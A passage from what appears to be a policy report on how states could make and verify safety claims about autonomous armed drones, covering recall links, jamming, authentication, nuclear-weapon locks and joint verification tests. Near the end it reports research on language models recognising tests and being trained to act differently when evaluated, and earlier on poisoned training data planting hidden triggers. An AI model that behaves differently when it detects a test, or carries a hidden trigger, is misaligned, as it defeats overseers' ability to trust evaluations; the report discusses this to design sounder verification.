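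Clear units let a rival compare a claim with what it sees. If a drone fleet makes 10,000 flights a year and at most one in 10,000 strays over the boundary, the rival's radar should record no more than about one crossing a year on average. If the claim were true and the crossings were unrelated, the chance of five or more in a year would be less than half a per cent, so a rival that recorded five could reasonably conclude that the claim was false.

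Nobody can demonstrate a probability as low as one in a billion by testing. Weaver explains in *One in a Million, Given the Accident* that too few nuclear weapons had been through accidents to give useful statistics. Engineers at Sandia, the laboratory responsible for the weapons' safety systems, therefore designed parts whose behaviour they could predict without knowing what the accident would be. Barriers keep stray electricity away from the detonators. A switch called a strong link lets the arming signal through only after receiving a complex pattern that is not stored in the weapon, and it locks if it receives the wrong one. A weak link, a part the weapon needs to detonate, fails in a fire before the barriers do. If two such safeguards fail independently, each one time in 1,000, both will fail one time in a million.

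Walske had written that he did not expect the standards to add to development time or cost, but compliance was slow. Weaver reports that only half the stockpile had the new safety system in 1990. *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), an expert panel's report for the House Armed Services Committee, found that many older weapons did not meet the design criteria of the time. No accident had ever produced a nuclear explosion, but a few dozen accidents are too few to confirm odds of one in a million. The panel wanted the burden of proof to fall on whoever said a weapon was safe.

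Part of the delay came from concern that any extra safety switch could stop a weapon from working when its owner wants to use it. The Army had objected to one for that reason in the late 1950s, and drone designers would face the same conflict.

### China's "unacceptable" weapons

China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) proposes a ban on "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it defines by five characteristics, none of them numerical. Such weapons are lethal, operate without human control throughout the task, cannot be terminated once started, kill regardless of conditions and targets, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations.

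The proposed ban covers only weapons with all five characteristics, so a developer could avoid it by adding an off switch, however slow or unreliable. A journal article quoted in *China's position on autonomous weapons* calls this an extremely high threshold. Chinese delegates whom its authors interviewed disagreed that the definition was narrow, because they expected technology to produce such weapons soon.

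The paper's standard for "acceptable" weapons is much harder to meet, because humans must be able to suspend them "at any time". Read literally, that would exclude any drone that has lost its link. Many real weapons fall between the two categories, because their commanders can stop them in some conditions but not in others. China would let each state choose its own measures for acceptable weapons. For a rival to check that a weapon "can be suspended", the state would have to specify how quickly the order takes effect, how often it works and in what conditions.

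### Why software is harder to specify than a mine

A self-destructing mine runs on a timer and a battery regardless of its surroundings, but a drone that recognises targets responds to what its camera detects, and nobody can list everything that might be over a busy strait. Boulanin and colleagues trace the core problem to this dependence on surroundings, because the person who launches the weapon does not know exactly what, when or where it will attack.

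Software faults also tend to affect a whole fleet. A bad battery usually disables one mine, but an unusual boat that confuses one drone's software will probably confuse every drone running the same version. Testing 100 drones may therefore reveal little more about that fault than testing one.

Shared faults also make it unreliable to multiply failure probabilities, as nuclear engineers did. Suppose a drone's boundary limit and its recall system each fail one time in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both will fail one time in a million. But if a tenth of boundary failures come from a software fault that also blocks recall, both will fail about one time in 10,000, a hundred times as often.

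A drone's software also changes, whereas a mine design can stay the same for decades. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered annual reviews of the Pentagon's autonomy directive to keep pace with AI. A state making a claim about a drone therefore has to specify the software version, and the claim no longer applies once that version is replaced.

A state can avoid some of these problems by using a simple circuit, separate from the learning software, to enforce limits on the weapon. The circuit could run the timer, count the attacks and receive the recall order, and it could cut power to the weapon regardless of the main computer's output. Engineers could then specify duration, engagements and recall almost as they would for a mine. The geographic boundary is harder to enforce because the circuit needs reliable data on the drone's location. The choice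 of targets would still depend on the learning software, so a rival should trust that claim least. The state would also miss some attacks, because sooner or later the circuit would cut power when a commander wanted to fire.

### A sample claim for a patrol drone

A complete claim might cover 40 armed drones that patrol a disputed strait. Like the 1968 standard, it would treat the time before an arming signal separately. At 10,000 flights a year, a rate of one unauthorised shot per million flights means an average of one such shot per century. That rate is too low to confirm by counting flights, so the evidence would have to come mainly from the design of the firing circuit. The rival could use its own radar to check whether the drones stayed within their boundary, but it would need access to the drones or their records to check most of the rest.

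> The government makes these peacetime claims about all 40 armed drones based on the strait, which together make about 10,000 flights a year on software version 4.2. (1) The drones patrol inside the area marked on the published chart. At most one flight in 10,000 crosses its edge by more than 500 metres. (2) Each drone takes off with its firing circuit disconnected, and only a signal from the named command post can connect it. The chance that a drone fires without this signal is at most one in a million per flight, including flights that end in a crash. (3) Each signal permits one attack and expires after ten minutes. Six hours after take-off, a separate timer disconnects the circuit for the rest of the flight. (4) The drones may attack only uncrewed boats. In trials covering the listed weather and light conditions, they attack at most one in 1,000 of the crewed boats they encounter. (5)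 While the link is working, a recall order disconnects the firing circuit within ten seconds in at least 999 of 1,000 attempts. Test results support this at a 95 per cent confidence level. (6) A drone that receives no genuine message for 30 seconds disconnects its firing circuit and flies home along the published route. (7) No drone can change these limits in flight. Engineers compare the stored limits before and after every flight and keep the results. (8) Every year, a team approved by both governments receives one drone, its manuals and 90 days to make another drone obey a false order. No team has succeeded. (9) The government will report any breach within 24 hours. It will announce new software 14 days before any armed drone flies with it, and will publish new claims for that version. The present claims end if war breaks out, or 30 days after the government withdraws them.

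## Keeping control when links are jammed or attacked

A drone can obey a recall order only if the order reaches it. In a war the enemy will try to jam the radio link, and armed forces add autonomy largely so that their drones can keep fighting when that happens. The recall channel is also a target, because an enemy who could forge the order could disarm a whole fleet. Making a drone easier for its commander to stop may therefore make it easier for the enemy to stop too.

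### Jamming and autonomy in Ukraine

Russia and Ukraine both jam each other's drones. *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained* (Laichter and Moroziuk, 2026) describes one Ukrainian antenna near the Belarusian border that helps keep Russian drones away from Kyiv. Engineers on both sides have found several ways around jamming, some of which better preserve a commander's ability to call off an attack.

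A cable preserves control best. A fibre-optic drone receives its pilot's commands through a thin glass fibre that it unreels as it flies, so it needs no radio signal that an enemy could jam or forge. The pilot can break off the attack at any moment until impact. According to *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026), such drones now make up 70 per cent of those in use in Ukraine's National Guard, up from about a fifth. But the fibre can snag, and it limits the drone's range to tens of kilometres, too short for long patrols over a strait.

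Other drones rely on software for the last part of the flight. In June 2026 pilots were still flying them to the target by hand, and Valle (2026), in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina*, judged that full autonomy was perhaps technically possible but hardly desirable for the military. By August, according to 24 Канал's *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (2026), Ukraine was increasingly using drones that can complete a mission after Russian jamming has cut the link. Such a drone is not an autonomous weapon if a person has already picked the target, but nobody can call off the attack once the link is gone.

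Russia's long-range Geran drones, based on the Iranian Shahed, can find their own way to a target. Ukraine therefore has to jam their satellite navigation instead of an operator's link, and Russia has been fitting antennas that resist this jamming (Mukhina, 2026, *Russia is working to modernize its weapons on every front*). Some Gerans can also navigate by comparing the ground with stored images (Murdoch, 2026, *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery*). A Ukrainian defence adviser quoted in UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine’s Electronic Warfare Defenses Can’t Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones* says that two jamming "domes" over Kyiv block the Shaheds that depend on GPS or radio, but autonomous ones still hit the city.

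Most of this evidence comes from Ukrainian officials and news outlets, but it is consistent. When a drone depends on an outside signal, the enemy attacks the signal and engineers try to remove the dependence. A recall receiver also depends on an outside signal. CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024) predicts that the United States and China would attack each other's communications in a war, and that any self-imposed limits on lethal autonomy would give way under the pressure. A rival should therefore give little weight to a promise of recall in wartime. The promise is more plausible on peacetime patrol, where jamming is rarer and having a drone disarmed matters much less to its owner.

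### Stop orders and permission to fire

A designer can make a drone stay armed until it receives an order to stop, or stay disarmed until it receives permission to fire. If jamming blocks these messages, the first drone stays armed and the second stays disarmed.

| Design | If the enemy jams the link | If the enemy forges a message |
|---|---|---|
| Armed until recalled | The drone stays armed | The drone disarms |
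| Disarmed until permitted | The drone stays disarmed, or disarms when its permission expires | The drone may fire |

A rival that fears an accidental attack should prefer the permission design, because the drone becomes harmless if its link breaks. But the drone's owner has to accept that anyone with a strong enough jammer can break the link.

American nuclear bombers used the permission design in the 1950s. Under a procedure then known as Fail Safe, bombers that took off on a warning flew to a set point and turned back unless they received a coded order to continue. When an American news agency described the procedure in April 1958, the Soviet Union complained to the UN Security Council, alarmed that the bombers had been flying towards it at all.

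One compromise is to require permission in peacetime and allow more autonomy in war. The safest way to switch between the two settings is by hand, for example with a plug that a technician fits on the ground, so that no radio message could change a fleet in the air. Drones already flying when a war began would stay in their peacetime setting, and the rival could keep them from fighting by jamming their links. The rival would also know that technicians could refit the rest of the fleet within hours.

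### What each safeguard costs

An authenticated recall order carries a check value, which the sender computes from the message and a secret key. The drone rejects any order whose value is wrong. With a 64-bit value, an attacker sending a million random guesses a second would need about 290,000 years on average to hit the right one. The order also needs a serial number or timestamp, because otherwise the attacker could record a genuine recall and replay it the next day. The drawback is having to manage the keys. If the whole fleet shares one key, a single captured drone can expose it, and if a unit loads the wrong key, its drones will reject genuine orders.

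Authentication does not prevent jamming, but a recall order contains so little information that it can get through jamming that would block a video feed. Suppose a drone is 100 kilometres from its base and one kilometre from an enemy jammer of equal power. Radio power falls with the square of distance, so the jamming arrives 10,000 times as strong as the signal from the base. Video at five million bits a second would be blocked. If the base instead sends a 200-bit recall order at 100 bits a second, spread over the same band of frequencies, each bit carries 50,000 times as much energy and the order can get through in two seconds. A jammer ten times as powerful would probably still block it. The owner must also buy a separate receiver, and a commander who has lost the video must decide without it whether to recall the drone.

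Expiry timers work even if no message arrives, but it is hard to choose how long they should run. Suppose ordinary interruptions to the link end at random after 20 seconds on average. A drone that disarms after 30 seconds of silence will disarm in more than one in five interruptions. Waiting two minutes cuts that to about one in 400, but it also lets the drone fly farther while armed and out of contact. At 50 metres a second, it can fly six kilometres in two minutes, compared with 1.5 kilometres in 30 seconds. In a narrow strait, the extra distance could take it to the other side.

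Geographic limits work only if the drone can determine its position. If it loses satellite navigation, it can fall back on inertial sensors, which estimate its position from its movements, but even good ones drift by about a nautical mile (1.85 kilometres) an hour. After six hours the error could be 11 kilometres, so a careful owner would have to keep the drone at least that far inside the boundary. Matching the ground below to stored images can correct the drift, but not over open water.

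A drone that loses its link can circle, fly home, land or destroy itself. Flying home saves an expensive aircraft, but the return can fail. In August 2010 an unarmed US Navy Fire Scout helicopter drone lost its link and did not follow its programmed return because of a software fault. It entered restricted airspace near Washington before operators regained control. In September 2009 the US Air Force lost control of a Reaper over northern Afghanistan and shot it down to keep it from crossing the border. Self-destruction stops a runaway drone and keeps the technology out of enemy hands, but a false alarm wastes the aircraft, and an explosion over a rival's territory could look like an attack. Disconnecting the firing circuit needs no navigation and harms nobody below, so it makes sense for a drone to do that first and then try to fly home.

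Requiring two people to authorise an attack protects against one rogue or panicking officer, but the same rule would be a mistake for recall. Suppose each of two officers can respond 95 per cent of the time, independently of the other. A recall that needs both will be unavailable almost one time in ten, compared with one time in 400 if either can send it. Requiring two people to arm a drone but only one to recall it slows attacks somewhat and lets a single disloyal officer ground the fleet.

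All these measures work better on a simple circuit separate from the AI software, because an attacker or a fault in the main computer can't block a recall order sent through it. If radio messages can only tighten the drone's limits during a flight, an attacker who breaks into the channel can't send the drone somewhere new. The separate circuit adds weight and parts that can fail, and the restriction on messages stops commanders from giving the drone a wider task after take-off. An attacker could still do harm by forging the message that connects the firing circuit, so that message needs the strongest protection.

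### What a rival could see from outside

CNAS says a rival can verify an uncrewed system's position, movements and routine behaviour. The rival can't easily verify whether the system is operating autonomously or by remote control, or what it is programmed to do in an emergency. A rival watching from a distance also couldn't see authentication, two-person authorisation or a separate safety controller. It might see a drone leave when its timer ran out, but not whether the firing circuit had disconnected.

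A rival can partly observe what a drone does when it loses its link, especially if the drone also switches on an agreed light or radio signal. The rival could jam a drone to see how it responds, and CNAS warns that states may provoke uncrewed systems to learn how their owners have programmed them. But the owner would have trouble telling such a test from preparations for an attack, and a drone that flew home would reveal only its peacetime setting.

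### How an outsider could take over

The radio link is the most obvious route for an attack. An outsider might forge commands, or steal a genuine key and send commands the drone cannot reject. Encryption and separate keys for each drone limit the damage.

An enemy can misdirect a drone with false navigation signals without access to its command link. Iran said it captured an American RQ-170 this way in 2011, by exploiting the drone's return-home function. The nearly intact airframe fits that account, but American officials blamed a malfunction. Even if they were right, a secret aircraft came down in a hostile country without destroying itself. In 2018 Israel shot down an Iranian drone that Israeli officers described as a copy of the RQ-170.

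Attackers can also get in through suppliers. In 2020 Russian intelligence hackers hid malicious code in an update from SolarWinds, an American software company, and about 18,000 customers installed it, including parts of the US government. The update carried the company's valid digital signature, which shows who released the software but doesn't protect against an attacker already inside the company. Attackers can tamper with hardware too. In September 2024 Israel detonated explosives it had built into thousands of Hezbollah's pagers before they were delivered.

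Attackers could also take a slower route and tamper with training data. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 doctored documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in language models of several sizes. The trigger only made the models produce gibberish, and nobody has publicly shown that the same approach works on a fielded weapon. But ordinary tests could easily miss a planted behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances.

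The company that makes an AI model can also shape its behaviour, and in 2026 the US government argued in court that this influence was a security risk. The Pentagon had told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of its Claude language models. Anthropic refused to drop terms that barred lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, and in March the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk. A Pentagon memorandum warned that Anthropic might disable a model or alter its behaviour during a military operation.

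Two courts, applying different laws, reached opposite conclusions about the U.S. government's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found the designation unlawful. The government had not rebutted evidence that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. Deployed models do not change by themselves, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before use. A month later, in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), two of three judges let a parallel designation stand. The majority wrote that the Pentagon had "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply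 chain risk*).

The majority of the appeals judges said manipulation does not require bad intent, while the dissenting judge would have limited the law to deceptive acts by hostile actors, as CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains. CCIA, a technology industry association, supported Anthropic in the case. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and the case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

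Evidence in the California case suggests that a supplier exerts influence through each new model it delivers rather than through a live connection, so testing should happen each time a model is replaced. Attestation, in which a device signs a statement about which software it is running, could show that a drone is running the tested version, but not that this version is free of hidden behaviour. A rival might welcome a supplier that refused to support autonomous attacks. However, if a company could block a weapon's use during an operation, the weapon's commanders would not fully control it.

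### The locks on American nuclear weapons

The United States faced a similar conflict over the nuclear weapons it had stationed with its NATO allies. In 1960 members of Congress and a weapons scientist, Harold Agnew, toured bases in Europe and found allied aircraft carrying American nuclear bombs, guarded by a lone American sentry. Agnew and engineers at Sandia, the weapons laboratory, promoted a coded switch inside the weapon that would keep it from arming until someone entered the right numbers.

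Officials worried about an ally seizing a nuclear weapon or "a psychotic attempt to fire one", according to documents published by the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington. The Joint Chiefs of Staff objected to putting locks on the weapons, arguing that no single device could increase both safety and readiness. Sandia's engineers first called the locks "prescribed action links", then changed "prescribed" to "permissive", which sounded less restrictive to the military. President Kennedy ordered the locks in June 1962 through *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), which covered all nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, including those with American forces.

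A permissive action link (PAL) follows the permission design, so the weapon stays locked if communications fail. For that reason, the US Navy kept PALs off its missile submarines, where the link was least reliable, for about three decades, through the end of the Cold War. It argued that a submarine might be unable to receive the code after an attack. In the 1990s, it gave each submarine a safe that the crew could open only with a code from outside.

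The United States told the Soviet Union about the locks almost at once. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described them in a public speech at Ann Arbor, Michigan. American officials hoped the disclosure would lead the Soviet Union to fit similar locks to its own weapons, because an unauthorised Soviet launch would kill Americans. They also wanted Soviet leaders, who feared that West Germany might gain control of nuclear weapons, to see the locks as evidence that the United States meant to prevent this.

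The United States disclosed the purpose of the locks on its nuclear weapons and roughly how they worked, but kept secret the codes, the circuit designs and the features that prevent someone from bypassing them. The Soviet Union later had its own locks, although it is unclear how much the American example influenced them. In a 1971 agreement, each country promised to maintain and improve, "as it deems necessary", its safeguards against unauthorised use. The agreement did not provide for inspections.

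Moscow therefore could not check that the locks were in place or that crews used them properly. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, later said that the Air Force had kept a related launch code on its Minuteman missiles set to eight zeros until 1977, which would have made that lock almost useless. The Air Force denied his claim.

### Sharing safety technology with a rival

Much of the technology for controlling drones could be shared more openly than the PAL designs were. A well-designed authentication system stays secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the keys, and banks already rely on published methods. A state could give its rival designs for a recall message, an expiry timer and a separate safety controller without revealing how its drones find targets. It would want to keep its keys secret, along with how its radio signals resist jamming.

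Lost-link rules are harder to share than the fact that a bomb has a lock. Knowing that American bombs had locks gave the Soviet Union little help in defeating the locks, but an enemy that knows a weapon's lost-link time limit knows how long to jam it. A state would therefore probably share only its peacetime rules.

A rival is also unlikely to accept finished equipment from the other side. After 2001 the United States spent almost $100 million helping Pakistan secure its nuclear weapons, the *New York Times* reported in 2007, but it did not hand over PALs. Some American officials feared that PALs would reveal too much about American weapons, and Pakistani officials feared that the devices might contain a hidden off switch. Two rivals with drones over the same strait would have the same suspicions. They would do better to exchange specifications and let each side build its own circuits.

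Sharing the design of a recall system would probably do more to make the rival's drones safer than to make the assuring state's claims believable. A government can publish a design and still leave the system out of its own drones. To believe the system is installed and works, the rival would have to see it stop a drone the owner had not specially prepared.

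## Demonstrations and joint tests

A government can demonstrate its recall system by inviting foreign officers to a range, flying a drone past them and ordering it home. The demonstration is weak evidence, because the government picks the drone, the crew and the day.

In a joint test, the rival helps design, observe or score the trial. The owner no longer controls what the rival sees, and the weapon may fail while the rival is watching.

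### How to run a test that a rival would believe

Take the claim that a recall order disconnects a patrol drone's firing circuit within ten seconds in at least 999 of 1,000 attempts. A joint test of that claim could go like this:

1. The two governments agree on the exact wording, including the software version, the weather and jamming it covers, and what counts as an attempt.
2. The owner lists the serial numbers of all 40 drones. On the morning of the test the rival draws 20 of them by lot, and the owner delivers those drones within hours, too soon to refit them. Random selection makes a pass much stronger evidence, as the earlier calculation showed.
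3. Each side writes half of the scenarios in advance and may strike out a few of the other's as dangerous or too revealing. A second draw decides which ones the crews will run.
4. The two sides buy several identical commercial meters to time when the current in the firing circuit stops. The rival picks which meters to use and takes some of the others home to dismantle.
5. Before the first trial, both sides sign the scoring rules. These state how many failures the claim can survive, and what happens if a meter breaks or a storm arrives.
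6. Both sides keep a copy of the raw data and publish at least the overall result.

The owner's right to reject scenarios protects its secrets but narrows what the test can prove. If the owner rejects every scenario with jamming, a pass is no evidence of how the weapon performs under jamming, and the published result should make that clear.

The United States and the Soviet Union never tested each other's weapons this way, but they ran two experiments on the instruments that inspectors would use. Both experiments had problems over details that such a procedure would settle in advance.

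### Measuring nuclear tests in 1988

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. The US Senate had not yet approved it when American officials began accusing the Soviet Union of "likely" violations in 1981.

Their evidence came from earthquake sensors outside the Soviet Union. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) explains why it was weak. The American formula for converting the strength of seismic waves into kilotons relied largely on explosions in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground weakens the waves. When scientists applied the formula to an 80-kiloton explosion in Alaska, it gave 300 kilotons. It also overestimated the size of Soviet tests in Kazakhstan. In 1977 the US Air Force's scientific reviewers accepted that the formula needed a correction, but recommended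 one about half as large as the data suggested, to avoid underestimating Soviet tests.

The Reagan administration wanted to replace seismic measurement with a method called CORRTEX. Engineers lower an electrical cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and how fast the cable shortens indicates the size of the explosion. The method requires foreign engineers at the test site and precise placement of the cable. Near the treaty limit, a one-metre error in placement changes the estimate by about 50 kilotons.

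The two governments agreed to try their methods on one explosion in each country. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*, scientists from the two countries' nuclear weapons laboratories had never worked together before. The first explosion took place in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and the second at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, on 14 September. According to a file list at the National Archives, what the teams exchanged at the Nevada test included Soviet data on rock properties and on the distances to the Soviet sensors, as well as timing measurements and five diskettes of data from the Americans.

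The Nevada result was embarrassing for the Americans. CORRTEX reportedly measured their own explosion at 155 to 163 kilotons, over the treaty limit, while Soviet seismic stations estimated it at 140. The Soviet news agency TASS ran the headline "American CORRTEX Registers American 'Violation'". American officials insisted that the explosion was below the limit, and may well have been right. They had said CORRTEX was accurate to within about 30 per cent, so a 140-kiloton explosion could produce a reading as high as 182.

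A joint test needs a rule for readings slightly over the limit. The 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty had what officials called a "whoops" clause, which tolerated one or two slight, unintended explosions over its yield limit each year. A drone test would need a similar rule for a recall measured at 10.2 seconds against a 10-second limit, on a meter accurate to half a second.

On the day of the second explosion, the White House said the experiments had demonstrated CORRTEX's "effectiveness and nonintrusiveness" (Reagan Library, 1988). The two governments then agreed on detailed verification rules, and the Senate unanimously approved the treaty in September 1990. The Soviet Union held its last nuclear test a month later, so American inspectors had almost no chance to use the method they had fought for.

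van der Vink and Paine think the whole effort was partly a diversion. CORRTEX works only if the host announces the test and lets engineers drill beside the bomb, so it could never catch a secret test under a complete ban, which the administration opposed. Paine worked for a group that campaigned for such a ban, but a former Pentagon official had described the same strategy in print in 1988. A state could stall over drones in a similar way, by offering test after test of its recall system while refusing to discuss where its drones patrol.

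The US government also refused to publish the yields of the Soviet explosion and five earlier Soviet tests, although the Soviet Union had reportedly agreed to their release. Independent scientists therefore could not use these figures to check the seismic method. To avoid this problem, two governments testing drones should agree before the first trial on what they will publish.

### Finding a warhead on a Soviet cruiser in 1989

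The second experiment concerned cruise missiles on ships, whose nuclear and conventional versions often look identical. The Soviet government wanted to limit the nuclear ones, but the American government argued that nobody could verify a limit, and the US Navy refused to let Soviet inspectors aboard. The Soviet Academy of Sciences therefore worked with an American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council. In *The Black Sea Experiment*, Cochran (2011) recalls organising the American side and later hearing that Mikhail Gorbachev had ordered the Soviet navy to supply a real warhead over the strenuous objections of a leading Soviet weapons designer.

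On 5 July 1989 the cruiser *Slava* lay at anchor off Yalta with a nuclear missile in one of its 16 launch tubes. Scientists tried seven detectors, and the Americans placed theirs on the loaded tube, about 70 centimetres from the warhead. *Gamma-Ray Measurements of a Soviet Cruise-Missile Warhead* (Fetter, Cochran and colleagues, 1990) reports 393 counts a second there, compared with 36 on the empty tube next to it and 11 on the open deck. From the energies of the gamma rays, the team identified uranium-235 and plutonium-239, the main ingredients of nuclear weapons. It calculated that its detector could probably have done so from about four metres away.

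*Measurements of Radiation from a Soviet Warhead* (Fetter and von Hippel, 1990) reports that a Soviet helicopter with a neutron detector did much better, detecting the warhead from as far as 76 metres. A Soviet detector on a ship alongside could not distinguish the warhead from the natural radioactivity of the cruiser's steel, and another on shore was too far away to detect it.

The hosts had told the visitors which tube held the warhead, so the experiment showed only that some detectors respond to an unshielded warhead in a known place, not that inspectors could find a hidden one. In a stricter test, the navy would have loaded some tubes in secret and asked the scientists to identify them. In a drone test, the rival's observers could likewise use their instruments to try to identify which of ten drones had a disabled recall receiver.

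The measurements confirmed the presence of a Soviet warhead, but they also revealed that its uranium was highly enriched and that some of it had come from reactor fuel. Fetter and colleagues concluded that such inspections do not reveal detailed design information, but Soviet weapons laboratories disagreed. Scientists at an American weapons laboratory later compared the data with their own designs and inferred the general type of warhead. Cochran considers that disclosure harmless.

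He also admits to stretching the rules. His hosts had told him the evening before that he could record for only ten minutes, and a KGB officer stood over the team to enforce the limit. The Americans collected about 24 minutes of data by adding "setup and calibration" periods. Inspectors who did that in a drone test would confirm the host's suspicion that they came to spy. The written protocol should state the time limit, and the instrument should switch itself off at that point.

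Months after the experiment, Cochran urged Colin Powell, the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, to remove short-range nuclear weapons from surface ships if the Soviet Union did the same. Powell refused, partly because there was no effective way to verify removal. In September 1991 President Bush announced that the United States would remove them anyway, and Gorbachev made a similar pledge eight days later. Neither side inspected the other's ships. The failed coup in Moscow that August probably did more to bring about these pledges than the detectors did. Cochran himself thinks the physics mattered less than the spectacle, because politicians who ignore a report will pay attention when scientists, congressmen and reporters gather around a warhead.

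### How many trials are enough

If a recall system fails with probability p on each attempt, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers usually rule out any value of p that would give such a run less than a 5 per cent chance, which means any value above about 3/n. Ten trials without a failure rule out only failure rates above roughly 26 per cent (3/n is less accurate when n is small), and 300 rule out rates above 1 per cent. To show that a system fails less than one time in 1,000, a state needs about 3,000 trials without a failure.

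That standard is hard on honest owners. A system that really fails only once in 10,000 attempts, ten times better than the claim, still has a 26 per cent chance of at least one failure in 3,000 trials. The scoring rules can allow for this by permitting a failure or two in a longer test, with the same protection for the rival:

| Failures allowed | Trials needed | Chance that a system failing once in 10,000 attempts passes |
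|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 74% |
| 1 | 4,750 | 92% |
| 2 | 6,300 | 97% |

Testing recall this many times is practical. At two minutes a trial, 3,000 trials take 100 hours, or five hours for each of 20 drones, and many can be done on the ground. The boundary claim takes much longer to test, because showing that at most one flight in 10,000 strays requires about 30,000 flights without a stray, or three years of the fleet's patrols. Testing the claim that a drone fires without permission at most once in a million flights would take 300 years.

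Testing a few drones thousands of times also provides little evidence about the rest. If four of the 40 drones have faulty receivers, a random sample of ten has a 30 per cent chance of missing all four, and a sample of 20 has about a 5 per cent chance.

A large fleet can fail often even if the system got a perfect score in testing. If a country flies 1,000 sorties a day and each one ends with a recall, a failure rate of one in 1,000 means one failure a day on average. At the same rate, the patrol fleet, with 10,000 flights a year, would have about ten failures a year if commanders recalled every flight, but only about one every ten years if they recalled one flight in a hundred. A rival should multiply any tested failure rate by the number of times the owner will rely on the system, and repeat the calculation if the fleet grows.

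### Why a good result may not last

In principle, every software update resets the count of clean trials to zero, and few governments will repeat 3,000 trials every month. They can avoid much of this work if the recall circuit is separate from the main computer. An update to the target-recognition software then doesn't change the circuit, and testers need only confirm that the circuit still works with the new software. But earlier evidence about how the drone chooses targets no longer applies after the update.

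The drones may also meet conditions that the trials left out, such as ice on an antenna or a fishing festival that fills the strait with boats. The Nevada formula failed this way in Alaska, where the rock was different. More trials on the same range would not help. The rival could instead draw scenarios from the logs of real patrols, giving more weight to the most unusual days, although the owner would have to share some of those logs.

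An intelligent enemy is a harder problem, because the 3/n rule assumes that future attempts will resemble past ones. A recall system might pass 3,000 trials in June and fail every time in July, after someone works out how to block it. Even if hired attackers have looked for a way to block it and found none, a rival should treat that result as valid only for a limited time.

The owner might also cheat by supplying specially prepared drones. Choosing drones by random serial number makes this harder, but it doesn't help if every drone in the fleet carries software that behaves well only during tests. Volkswagen sold millions of diesel cars with such software, which detected the official emissions test from signs such as steering wheel position and turned up the pollution controls. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides. The fraud came to light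 after researchers in West Virginia measured exhaust during ordinary driving. Software attestation would not have exposed it, because the tested cars ran the same code as those on the road.

### AI systems that recognise a test

Volkswagen's engineers wrote their test-detector deliberately, but large AI models can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 language models records of AI systems at work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. Given one record of each kind, the models would rate the test as more test-like 76 to 89 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Within each company's family of closed models, the newest did best. A 2025 study cited in the paper found scores as high as 95 per cent when the records showed AI agents carrying out tasks, which is closer to what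 a drone does than chatting is.

Models may recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined the internal activity of six models and found that all of them represented tests and real use differently.

It is less clear whether this changes what the models do. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one 2026 study in which models that said they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise would. In a 2025 experiment, however, researchers successfully trained a model to act differently when it recognised a test. The same paper notes that an outside evaluator declined to judge one model's alignment because the model seemed to have recognised the evaluation. After months of drone trials, a rival's scientists could likewise have a clean score that they don't know how to interpret.

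These findings concern language models. The small image-recognition networks in many of today's drones probably have no concept of being tested, although they may still respond to the unusual scenery of a test range. The risk grows as armed forces use larger models to help plan patrols or choose targets. It barely affects recall orders handled by a simple, separate circuit, because the circuit contains no learning software that could recognise a test.

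The best defence when testing target choice is to make the test part of ordinary work. During a routine patrol, the operators could leave the firing circuit disconnected while it signals to the main computer that it is connected. The two sides would then direct a crewed boat into the drone's path and record whether the computer gives the order to fire. The computer should receive the same inputs as on any other patrol. The boat's crew could be killed if the weapon fired, so engineers would first have to establish that the disconnected circuit cannot fire it. The drone would also be unable to defend anything during the patrol.

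### Simulation and proof

A simulator can fly three million patrols in the time a real fleet flies a few hundred, but a clean record in simulation is good evidence about real drones only if the simulator is accurate. The two sides could check its accuracy by running 200 of its scenarios with real drones and comparing the outcomes. Even if all 200 matched, under the 3/n rule the simulator could still be wrong in up to 1.5 per cent of situations, which is 15,000 times a claimed failure rate of one in a million.

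Simulation is more useful for finding faults. The rival's engineers could submit thousands of unusual scenarios, look for the ones in which the drone makes a mistake, and ask to see those tested on the range. The owner could run the scenarios on its own computers, with observers in the room, to keep its code secret. This would still help a potential enemy learn what confuses its drones, so the owner would probably insist on limiting the number of scenarios.

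For the rarest failures, the most convincing evidence may be a formal proof. This is a mathematical argument, which a computer can check line by line, that a program meets a written specification for every possible input. The controller on a patrol drone's firing circuit is small enough for one. Its specification might be:

The circuit is connected only if the last permission is less than ten minutes old, no attack or recall has followed it, the last genuine message is less than 30 seconds old, and the flight has lasted less than six hours.

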